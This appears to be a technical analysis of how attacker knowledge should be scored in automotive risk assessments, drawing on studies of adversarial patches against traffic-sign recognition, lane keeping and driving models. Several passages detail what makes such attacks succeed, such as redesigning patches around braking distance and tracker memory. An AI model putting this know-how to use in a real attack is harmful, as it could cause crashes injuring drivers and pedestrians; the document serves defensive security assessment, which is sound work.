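| Kind of knowledge | Highest level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the car | Confidential | Tests on production units show that buyers cannot read them out, and an audit covers every organisation with a copy |
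| Parameters only on the maker's servers | Strictly confidential | An audit confirms that only a few individuals have access |
| Architecture | Restricted | The design is unpublished, not on a short list of likely choices, and not recoverable from the chip |
| Training data | Confidential | The images are the maker's own, and only particular teams can see them |
| Training method | Confidential | No paper or patent describes it, and only one team knows it |
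| Task and labels | Public | None, since drivers can see which signs the car recognises |
| Defences | Confidential | The defence is unusual and not recoverable from the car; whether the model has one at all is too easy to guess |
| Preprocessing | Restricted | Buyers cannot read the code or work out the steps by experiment |
| Detailed outputs | Confidential | Only one team knows how to read them, and neither workshop tools nor the unit's connections reveal them |

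A "strictly confidential" rating is hard to defend for anything in the car, because that level limits access to a few individuals, while the factory, the suppliers and the update system all handle the parameters. To justify even a "confidential" rating, the maker would have to show that side-channel attacks fail and also test the finished unit's debugging ports, startup checks and memory, where attackers have succeeded more often.

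A lasting classification is easiest to justify for the maker's own training images, because the car can work without containing them. Staff or suppliers could still steal them, but an attacker does not get the files by buying a car. For the parameters, the rating should name the software version and the supporting tests, so that the team knows to lower the level when someone publishes an extraction from the same chip.

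## Whether hidden parts of the surrounding system stop the attack

An attack that causes an error in the camera model does not always change what the car does. Other components process the picture before it reaches the model and decide how to use the model's output, and makers often keep the design of these components secret too. If these components stop attacks that work on the model alone, a maker could claim knowledge points for that secrecy.

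Kühr, Hamad and colleagues describe how an image is processed before it reaches the model in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. A lens focuses light on a sensor, and an image signal processor reconstructs the colours, reduces noise, adjusts the tones and may crop, shrink or compress the picture. Many of these steps differ between manufacturers, and each can spoil a pattern that the attacker calculated for a clean digital image. After the model, a tracker links detections from successive frames. The system may then compare the result with data from other sensors or a map (sensor fusion), before a planner chooses a path and speed and a controller steers and brakes.

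### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on complete cars. They used four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and did not disclose which ones, but named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars by attaching printed patches. Without knowing the architecture or parameters of the cars' own models, they reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and prepared each on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

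| Car and sign | Attacks that succeeded, out of 6 | Car stores a sign once detected |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on research models. The published rates also did not reliably predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car. RP2 was one of the two that succeeded, although its published rate was the lowest, at 18.9%.

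Six failures are weak evidence that a particular car is safe. If every new pattern had the same independent chance of success, six failures would still be compatible with a chance of up to 39%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker could also try another 100 patterns in about five hours, at the researchers' pace of about three minutes per run. They tested 14 signs three times each in a little over two hours.

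### Signs the car keeps in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory explained part of the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker drops an object after about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

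To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. Making a false sign appear requires only one success. Suppose the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding: xᵐ; adding a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

The system's memory protects a real stop sign from being hidden, but it also makes a fake one more dangerous. With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time, while adding a fake one succeeds 96.9% of the time.

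The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the camera can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. The slow test speed therefore made hiding attacks less likely to succeed. If d is 50 m and t is one second, a car has about 22 chances to store the sign at 5 mph and 4.5 at 25 mph. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The formula may also underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed, since a pattern that works at 20 m will often work at 15 m too.

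Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate results for research models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average over distances | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, with the model's parameters | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, with the model's parameters | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, with the model's parameters | 47.5% | 5.2% |
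| Average of the three attacks, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Memory hindered attackers whether or not they had the model's parameters, so this protection does not come from hiding the model. Memory also does not explain which cars resisted, since C1 had no memory and withstood every attack, while C2 had memory and failed to recognise two of the altered stop signs. The researchers could not determine why, but suggested that manufacturers may tune their systems differently for different signs.

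An attack that changes one speed limit into another also depends on a hidden rule about which reading the car keeps. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack must work when the car is close to the sign, but if the first reading stays, it must work from far away. An attacker can find out which rule applies without the design documents by buying a car and showing it two different signs in succession.

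### Tracking between frames

A tracker typically starts following an object after detecting it in several frames in a row and drops it only after missing it in several in a row. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the others. The chance of hiding it in six frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the tracker waits for 40 misses, the chance falls to 1.5%. At 20 frames a second, 40 frames last two seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels 31 m.

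Wang, Luo and colleagues measured this effect in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from different distances and recorded how often four detectors missed them. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller like the one in the driver-assistance software OpenPilot.

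The attackers had the detectors' parameters, and their best attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked mainly at long range, and the tracker picked up the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one attacked detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

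The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter, from the point where the camera can first detect the sign to the last point where the car can still stop. They also changed how often the optimisation practised on each apparent size. A sign of real size L at distance D appears in the image with size

s = Lf/D,

where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s², so small, distant signs deserve most of the practice. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign before and after the redesign.

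| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The attackers did not need the tracker's exact settings. One redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs across three tracker settings and two braking strengths, compared with 18% for the original. The redesign relied on braking distances and camera geometry, which anyone can estimate or measure. The study did not combine it with a transfer attack, so an attacker without the detector's parameters might do much worse.

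Tracking also protected pedestrians less. When pedestrians wore patterned T-shirts from an earlier attack, the simulated car hit them in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%.

### Rules that overrule the model

Some driving systems check the model's answer against other information. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested NEAT, TCP and Rails, three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a research competition held in a driving simulator. The attackers had the parameters of each program's model but no access to the rest of the program.

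A patch on the road made all three driving programs stop the car. Steering attacks were much harder. On TCP and NEAT, patches changed the direction that the model recommended, but the car kept to its lane. Both programs have a rule that ignores the model's path if it points too far from the next GPS target. The car stayed in its lane even when the researchers replaced the model's recommendation with a constant left turn.

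When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's GPS rule, the patch worked. It still failed on NEAT, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering. They calculated from the routes alone that the GPS rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

Even complete knowledge of the model would not help an attacker in those locations, because fully controlling the model's output would not be enough for the attack to succeed. Knowing the rule could still help the attacker choose a different location. An attacker with the design documents could calculate where the rule would allow an attack, while one with only a purchased car would have to find such places by driving.

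### Patches made for a similar driving model

An attacker can also watch the car's reactions and correct the attack as it proceeds. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called *JackZebra*, in which the attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of their car. The screen shows one of five patches, each of which makes the victim steer in a particular direction. A rear camera records how the victim responds, and the software switches patches if the victim drifts from the route the attacker wants.

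When the attacker had the driving model's parameters, the attack led simulated cars to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, both for TCP and for a different driving model, SimLingo. The TCP result seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' failed steering attacks. The continual corrections may keep each deviation too small to trigger the GPS rule. However, the two teams used different versions of TCP, and it is unclear whether both applied the rule.

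Sun and colleagues also prepared patches on one version of TCP and used them against two others on four routes. The cars followed 100% of the attacker's route in every test of one target, and between 79% and 100% in tests of the other, which the researchers had trained further. But all three versions used the same kind of image network, ResNet-34, and differed mainly in the layers that turn its output into a path. As the tests on deepfake detectors showed, attacks transfer much better between models that share such a network. The result suggests that a software update may not stop an attack, but it provides little evidence about makers whose models have a different origin.

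The same study tested a hidden image-processing step, a filter that smooths areas with unusually sharp contrasts, which are common in adversarial patches. With the filter, successful hijacks fell from 13 to 9 out of 14, although the victims still followed 92% of the attacker's route on average. Four of the five failures came in the last 2% of the route. The attacker had not redesigned the patches for the filter, so keeping the filter secret would have gained the maker very little.

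### Unknown image processing and other sensors

Attackers can prepare for image processing they know nothing about by making the pattern work under many random changes in brightness, size and viewing angle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) used 32 new variations at each of the 3,000 steps in calculating the pattern, for a total of 96,000.

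The researchers used their own surrogate models to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, then showed the signs on a television and filmed them from different angles. They tested the pictures on a different classifier because they could not use a production car, whose sign recognition worked only while driving. They then printed a selection of the most promising signs and drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

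About 40% of the printed signs succeeded, usually on every lap. The researchers knew nothing about the car's recognition model or image processing and saw only the final output, which they recorded from the car's internal network. They counted a sign as successful if the car read the wrong limit or if its recognition system froze for about a minute. They counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues would have counted it as a success. The different goals, the selection from 1,500 candidates and the use of one older car probably all contribute to the gap between 40% and 6.7%.

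More recent patches also still work after being printed and filmed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates for printed patches recorded in real scenes. These recordings include the effects of the printer and camera, but success on them does not show that a car would brake or steer wrongly.

Sensor fusion is harder for an attacker to prepare for if the sensors measure different things. A sticker that hides a pedestrian from a camera does not hide them from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. However, lidar cannot read a speed limit printed on a flat sign. A map could supply the limit, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found no evidence of a map check in the manuals or websites of 12 of the 13 brands they examined. Their temporary signs were not on any map, so a map could not have made the attacks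 fail.

Attackers can also target several sensors together. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical objects misled camera and lidar at the same time. Lin and Chen (2021), in *SecureNN*, summarise what appears to be an attack of this kind, which succeeded more than 91% of the time on industry-grade driving systems and had a 100% crash rate. Combining sensors can therefore fail to stop an attack, but these results don't measure how often an attacker could defeat an unfamiliar production system.

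### Early attacks on lane keeping

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues attacked the production lane-keeping system of a Tesla Model S with 2018 software, without understanding all of the system. They looked for small road markings that the car would mistake for a lane, and they called the attack black-box because they did not use the model's parameters.

They did, however, reverse-engineer the car's software to find where it stored the camera image and the detected lanes. This let them alter the image digitally, observe the result and search automatically for the least noticeable marking that produced a false lane. They then put markings on the ground and misled the car in its automatic steering mode. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) says the need for reverse engineering limits the attack's practicality.

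*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the attackers optimised the visibility of the false lane instead of the car's movement because they did not know how later components used the lane detection. The attack still worked. Sophos, a security company, quoted a report on a Tesla lane test which concluded that the car based its driving decision on camera lane recognition alone, so no other sensor could correct the mistake.

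A standard safety function may not stop such an attack either. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) misled automated lane centring with patches that looked like dirt on the road. In their tests, the car crashed every time, even with automatic emergency braking.

### Secrecy or robustness

These studies show that information about the system can help an attacker, so a maker can argue that they justify points for a hidden system. Attacks that often transferred between research models mostly failed on production cars, and an attack that had always failed often succeeded after it was redesigned around tracking and braking.

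The weakness of this argument is that the attackers obtained the useful information without the maker's documents. Wang, Xie and colleagues discovered the memory by experimenting with cars. Wang, Luo and colleagues needed only an estimate of the braking distance and a cautious assumption about the tracker. Morgulis and colleagues knew nothing about the image processing and still fooled the car. The surrounding system made these attacks harder, but that difficulty should be rated under elapsed time, expertise and equipment.

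A robust system should earn points under those factors whether or not its design is secret. If a car resists every pattern that a capable team tries for a month, the rating should reflect at least that month of work. The maker would keep those points even if it published the design, as long as publishing it did not make the attack easier.

A carmaker could test whether publishing its confidential documents about tracking, fusion and planning would make an attack easier. It would hire two equally skilled teams and give both the same car, surrogate models and equipment, but give the documents to only one. Both teams would try to cause the same harm on a test track, and the carmaker would compare how long they took.

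| Result | What the rater should score |
|---|---|
| Both teams succeed in about the same time | That time, with no points for the documents |
| The team without documents takes longer | The easier of the two attacks, after adding the documents' points to the informed team's score |
| Only the team with documents succeeds | The documents' full points, unless a longer search would probably succeed |
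| Neither team succeeds | The time and expertise that the failed attempts support, with no points for the documents |

Suppose a team with the confidential documents needs a week (1 point) and a team without them needs a month (4 points), with all other requirements equal. By the earlier formula, keeping the documents secret then adds 3 points instead of 7. If the team without them needs six months (17 points), secrecy adds the full 7.

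None of the studies described here made this comparison. The closest, the work on tracking, compared attacks that ignored the surrounding system with attacks that took it into account, but the latter used no secret documents. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing attacks on real hardware while the vehicle responds to them, because success against one component may not affect the whole system. For a points claim, such a test would also need realistic speeds and enough different patterns to make a failure informative, which six patches at 5 mph would not provide.

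## One attack rated under each view

Few published risk assessments rate attacker knowledge for attacks on machine-learning models, and those that do define it in different ways. The knowledge rating for a printed pattern that makes a car misread a road sign can be high, medium or low, depending on the definition.

### How published analyses scored knowledge

Kühr and colleagues rated 38 published attacks on vehicle camera pipelines with factors from ISO/SAE 21434. They based the knowledge score on each paper's threat model, giving 0 points to black-box attacks, 5 to gray-box attacks and 11 to white-box attacks. Under this rule, a white-box attack scores 11 even if anyone can download the target model or the same pattern would also mislead a model the attacker has never seen.

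The four attacks that used stickers or printed images all assumed white-box or gray-box knowledge. Kühr and colleagues rated two of them as low risk and two as medium. The five physical attacks they rated as high risk were all black-box and used projectors, lasers or other light sources.

They also left out elapsed time, because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware, and they based the window of opportunity on distance. An attack that works from up to 10 metres away scores 1 point, and one that needs the attacker within 10 centimetres scores 10. The grade limits stayed the same. Without elapsed time, the highest possible sum falls from 57 to 38, so 11 points for knowledge make up 29% of the maximum instead of 19%. The omission matters particularly for transfer attacks, because building a surrogate model to work around a secret mostly takes time, and the attacker would get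 no points for that work.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapted the car standard to Google's Gemini assistants. It defined "restricted" knowledge as the victim's email address and reserved "critical" for the assistant's implementation. *RMF* expresses knowledge as a number of steps. Ud din and Ahmed defined confidential knowledge as the equations of the car's motion and the settings of the filter that estimates its position.

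Scores based on such different definitions are not comparable. The ratings below follow ENISA's rule, so a path gets points only for information the attacker needs.

### Rating the transfer attack

Suppose an attacker sticks a printed pattern on a 30 km/h sign to make a car read it as 80 km/h. The car adjusts its speed to the limits it reads, so it may accelerate where children cross the road. The team therefore rates the impact as severe. The carmaker developed the sign recogniser itself and keeps the parameters secret.

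We assume that the transfer attack takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) to prepare surrogates and print the best patterns, since someone has to adapt published methods to a new target. The equipment is standard (0). The window of opportunity is easy (1) because anyone can walk up to a road sign, although the attacker must choose one that the victim will pass. These four factors add up to 11 points.

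| Level given for knowledge | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value at severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | High | 5 |
| Restricted | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Confidential | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Strictly confidential | 22 | Low | 3 |

The attacker does exactly the same work in all four cases. If the attack needs no secret, only the 11 points are correct.

Rating the knowledge "restricted" or "confidential" gives the same grade, but rating it "public" gives a different one. Even "strictly confidential" leaves a risk value of 3, at which organisations commonly act, according to Breier and Hou. When the impact is severe, the classification therefore affects how urgent the problem looks but probably not whether the team treats it.

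The classification matters more if the impact is only major, for instance because the car displays the limit but leaves the driver in control. The four risk values are then 4, 3, 3 and 2. A team that wrongly chose "strictly confidential" might do nothing about an attack whose correct risk value is 4.

### Four paths to the same misreading

The attacker could also steal the parameters, experiment on a donor unit, or print a pattern that someone else has already worked out. The table gives each path a score for the information the attacker needs.

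| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen parameters | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 15 | Medium |
| Transfer | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Queries on a donor unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Printing a finished pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |

An attacker with the stolen parameters can calculate the pattern directly, so the table lists the time needed as up to a week. Knowledge scores 7 because "confidential" is the highest level a maker could justify for parameters that are in every car.

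The table's ratings for the query attack are for an attacker who feeds images straight into the camera unit's electronics, which requires specialised equipment but takes no more than a week. Showing the images on a screen would need only standard equipment. If that took up to a month, the sum would be 11 instead of 12.

The last path exists only if someone has published a pattern that works unchanged on this car. Until then, the transfer attack is the easiest path. Under the highest-path rule, its 11 points make the whole threat scenario highly feasible, with a risk value of 5.

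Publishing a pattern reduces the lowest sum from 11 to 1 but does not change the grade or the risk value. A team that records only the grade will therefore miss that the attack has become more dangerous, since it no longer takes an expert and a month of work.

By the table, a defence lowers the rating to medium only if both attacks then score at least 14. If the carmaker makes the model resistant to transfer attacks alone, the query attack still scores 12 and the rating stays high.

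### Where the three views disagree

A rater who treats every model as publicly known also scores the attack with stolen parameters at 0 for knowledge. The attack's sum falls to 8, which makes it the easiest path until someone publishes a pattern. A rater who awards points for the secrecy of the file adds 7 to every path, whether or not the attacker needs the file. The table shows the lowest sum among the available paths under each of these two approaches and when each path is scored separately.

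| Situation | Every model public | Points for the file's class | Each path separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and query attacks work as assumed | 8, high | 15, medium | 11, high |
| Transfer and query attacks each take up to six months | 8, high | 15, medium | 15, medium |
| Someone publishes a finished pattern | 1, high | 8, high | 1, high |

If the transfer and query attacks work as assumed, the points for the file's class lower the rating without justification. A more careful supporter of secrecy would first ask the carmaker to prove that attackers need the parameters. The carmaker could not do so, so the rating would be high.

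If both attacks take up to six months, their sums rise to 24 and 28, and stealing the parameters becomes the easiest path. Secrecy then matters, so the rater who assumes everything is public overstates the feasibility. The carmaker can correct this by supplying the proof that Breier and Hou require, which brings the knowledge score to 7 and the sum to 15.

All three views can therefore lead to the same rating when good evidence is available. They differ mainly in what the team should record before anyone has tested the attacks. Under one view, the team records a high rating that the carmaker can lower with proof. Under another, it records a medium rating that stands until someone demonstrates an easier attack. Under the third, which scores each path separately, the team has no rating to record until it has estimated how long the transfer and query attacks take.

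Classifying the file as strictly confidential leads to a further mistake if the team considers only the transfer attack. With 11 points for knowledge on every path, that attack scores 22 and rates low, but the attack with stolen parameters scores 19 and rates medium. Even a rater who accepts the classification should therefore not rate the threat scenario low.

### The same attack on the smartcard scale

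For identification, ENISA's smartcard scale gives 3 points for work that takes less than a month, 5 for an expert and 1 for standard equipment. The exploitation score assumes a layman (0 points) prints and mounts the pattern within a day (3) using standard equipment (2).

| Attack path | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Resists attackers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen parameters (sensitive) | 12 | 5 | 17 | Basic attack potential |
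| Transfer | 9 | 5 | 14 | No rating |
| Queries on a donor unit | 10 | 5 | 15 | No rating |

"No rating" means the product does not qualify for even the lowest level of resistance, which starts at 16 points. The transfer attack is again the easiest path, so keeping the parameters secret does not help the product qualify.

If an evaluator wrongly added points for secrecy to the transfer attack, the total would be 16 for restricted information, 18 for sensitive and 20 for critical, all within the basic band. If the evaluator also wrongly added points for critical information in both phases, the total would be 25, enough for "moderate" resistance. In the car standard's table, wrongly adding points for secrecy can move the rating by two grades, from high to low.

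The smartcard scale is weak here because it replaces the window of opportunity with the number of product samples the attacker needs, so placing a sign at the roadside unnoticed adds no points. The result also depends on the pattern working unchanged on other cars. If each follower had to be an expert (4) and spend up to a month (6) designing a new pattern, exploitation would score 12 and the total would be 21, in the "enhanced-basic" band.

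### When knowledge decides the grade

The assumptions behind the transfer attack can be disputed, so the table varies them one at a time and gives the rating at each level of attacker knowledge.

| Changed assumption | Other four factors | Public | Restricted | Confidential | Strictly confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Up to a week | 8 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
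| Up to six months | 24 | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Proficient attacker | 8 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Several kinds of expert | 13 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Moderate window | 14 | Medium | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Specialised equipment | 15 | Medium | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Finished pattern available | 1 | High | High | High | High |

In general, restricted information changes the grade only if the other four factors add up to 11–13, 17–19 or 22–24. Confidential information changes it for any sum from 7 to 24, and strictly confidential information changes it for any sum from 3 to 24. At 25 points or more, the rating is already very low.

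Elapsed time can affect the rating more than the attacker's knowledge does. An attack that takes slightly more than a month scores 17 for time instead of 4, a difference of 13 points, while strictly confidential knowledge scores 11. A team should therefore find out how long the attack takes before it argues about the classification. It should also treat an estimate of about a month with caution, because a few days either way can move the rating by two grades.

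The window of opportunity needs the same care, because moving it from easy to moderate adds 3 points, as many as restricted knowledge does. Two analysts who agree about the model may still rate the window differently if one pictures a quiet country road and the other a junction with security cameras.

### Counting one secret twice

A less obvious mistake in the 18-point rating for the transfer attack at the confidential level is that it includes both 7 points for the secret parameters and 4 for a month of work, although no attacker needs both. The attacker spends most of that month building surrogates because the parameters are missing. Someone who steals the parameters needs only a week and scores 15, while someone who builds surrogates needs no secret and scores 11.

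With w points for the other four factors when the attacker has the secret, K for the secret and t extra for working around it, the earlier formula gives a correct sum of

w + min(K, t),

while a rater who counts both obstacles gets w + K + t. The difference is max(K, t), so the mistake always adds the larger of the two amounts. Here w = 8, K = 7 and t = 3, which gives 11 points for the easier attack and 18 for the mistaken sum. If working around the secret took up to six months, t would be 16. The correct sum would be 15, a medium rating, and the mistaken one would be 31, far into the very low band.

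Breier and Hou's checklist for reviewing a risk assessment includes the rule that "each consideration enters once". To apply this rule to knowledge, a rater can ask whether an attacker who already had the secret would still have to do the work. If not, the secret and the work are alternatives, so only one counts. Suppose instead that an attacker needs a confidential description of the image processing and must also spend a month building surrogates of the model. Both count, because the description does not replace the surrogates.

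Published ratings may contain this mistake too. For time, ud din and Ahmed gave 4 points to the attacker with design data and 1 to the attacker who recorded network traffic, although the two attacks differ mainly in how they predict the car's position. They explain the higher scores by noting that the equations and filter settings are design data. If the extra weeks are for obtaining that data, the 7 points for knowledge already cover them. Allowing only a week, which scores 1 point, would reduce the sum from 21 to 18 and raise the rating from low to medium.

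### Choosing a level

A rater should choose "public" if someone has caused the same misreading using public data, published methods and products that anyone can buy. The rater should also start from "public" when nobody has tested the model.

"Restricted" might fit a workshop manual that explains how to feed images into the camera unit. A query attack that depends on this manual would score 15 instead of 12 and rate medium. But if the attacker can get the same answers by showing the camera pictures on a screen, that attack scores 11 and the threat scenario still rates high. The rater should therefore check whether the attacker can get the answers without the manual before counting it in the rating.

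The "confidential" level needs the most scrutiny because its 7 points change the grade for a wide range of attacks. The transfer attack could correctly score 18 if an audit confirmed that the carmaker's own photographs were confidential and surrogates trained on public images failed. The team would still have to check the other paths.

The rating "strictly confidential" fits only a model that runs on the carmaker's servers. Even then, an attack path that misleads the model through queries scores 0 for knowledge.

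For any level above public, the evaluator should record which item the attacker needs, who holds it and which tests were run without finding a substitute. "The model is confidential" is too vague, because a later reviewer could not tell whether "the model" means the parameters, the training images or a manual.

### A test that could earn the points

A carmaker that wants points for secrecy can extend the earlier comparison of two teams to all four levels of knowledge. One team would attack the production car with only public information, a second would also have the restricted documents, a third would also have the confidential material, and a fourth would have the strictly confidential material as well. If one team did all the tests in turn, it would improve with practice, and the later secrets would look more useful than they are.

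In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks on programs that detect malicious messages on a car's internal network. How well the attacks worked depended strongly on the attacker's knowledge, but also on data quality and the detector targeted. A carmaker therefore cannot use results from someone else's model to justify the points it assigns for its own.

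All the teams should pursue the same goal, and the carmaker should define success before they start. For example, a printed sign might have to cause the chosen misreading in at least half of approaches at normal road speed. Each team should use several surrogates, including defended and undefended models with different architectures and pretraining. The team should count an attack as successful if a pattern from any surrogate works, because an attacker with a donor unit can try them all.

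Each team also needs a stated query budget that matches the time score the carmaker hopes to justify. At one picture a second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours, so failing after that many cannot justify any points for elapsed time. A day allows 86,400 queries and a week about 605,000. To get credit for an attack lasting more than a week, the carmaker would have to let the team query for longer than a week or show that further queries had stopped helping.

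The following invented results illustrate the scoring. Each team consists of experts (6) with standard equipment (0), and the window is easy (1).

| Most closely guarded information supplied | Time to success | Time points | Knowledge points | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 months | 17 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Restricted | 3 weeks | 4 | 3 | 14 | Medium |
| Confidential | 4 days | 1 | 7 | 15 | Medium |
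| Strictly confidential | 1 day | 0 | 11 | 18 | Medium |

The lowest sum is 14, so the threat scenario rates medium, with a risk value of 4. If all the information were public, the attack would take a day and score 7, a high rating. Secrecy therefore adds 7 points and improves the rating by one grade.

The restricted documents are the weakest point, because they save an attacker more than two months but add only 3 points to the attack's score. If the carmaker protected them well enough to count as confidential, the attack that uses them would score 18. The lowest score would then be 15, from the team with the rest of the confidential material, so the rating would remain medium rather than fall to low.

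The carmaker should report the strongest attack at each level instead of the average, together with its success rate and how reliably it works when repeated.

A failed test is harder to convert into points. Suppose a team has the same chance of success every day and needs a month on average. It would fail for the whole first month about 37% of the time (e⁻¹), so one failed month is weak evidence that the attack takes longer than a month. To be 95% confident that the average exceeds a month, the carmaker would need about three months of failed attempts, since e⁻³ is about 5%. Three teams that each failed for a month would provide the same evidence if they worked independently and used different methods.

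The result applies only to the tested software and the attacks known at the time. Breier and Hou reopen a rating when the architecture changes or someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. For a sign recogniser, the carmaker should at least repeat the test with public information after each model update and whenever a much stronger transfer or query attack appears. If the team using public information succeeds in three weeks instead of three months, its sum falls from 24 to 11 and the rating becomes high, even if none of the carmaker's secrets have leaked.
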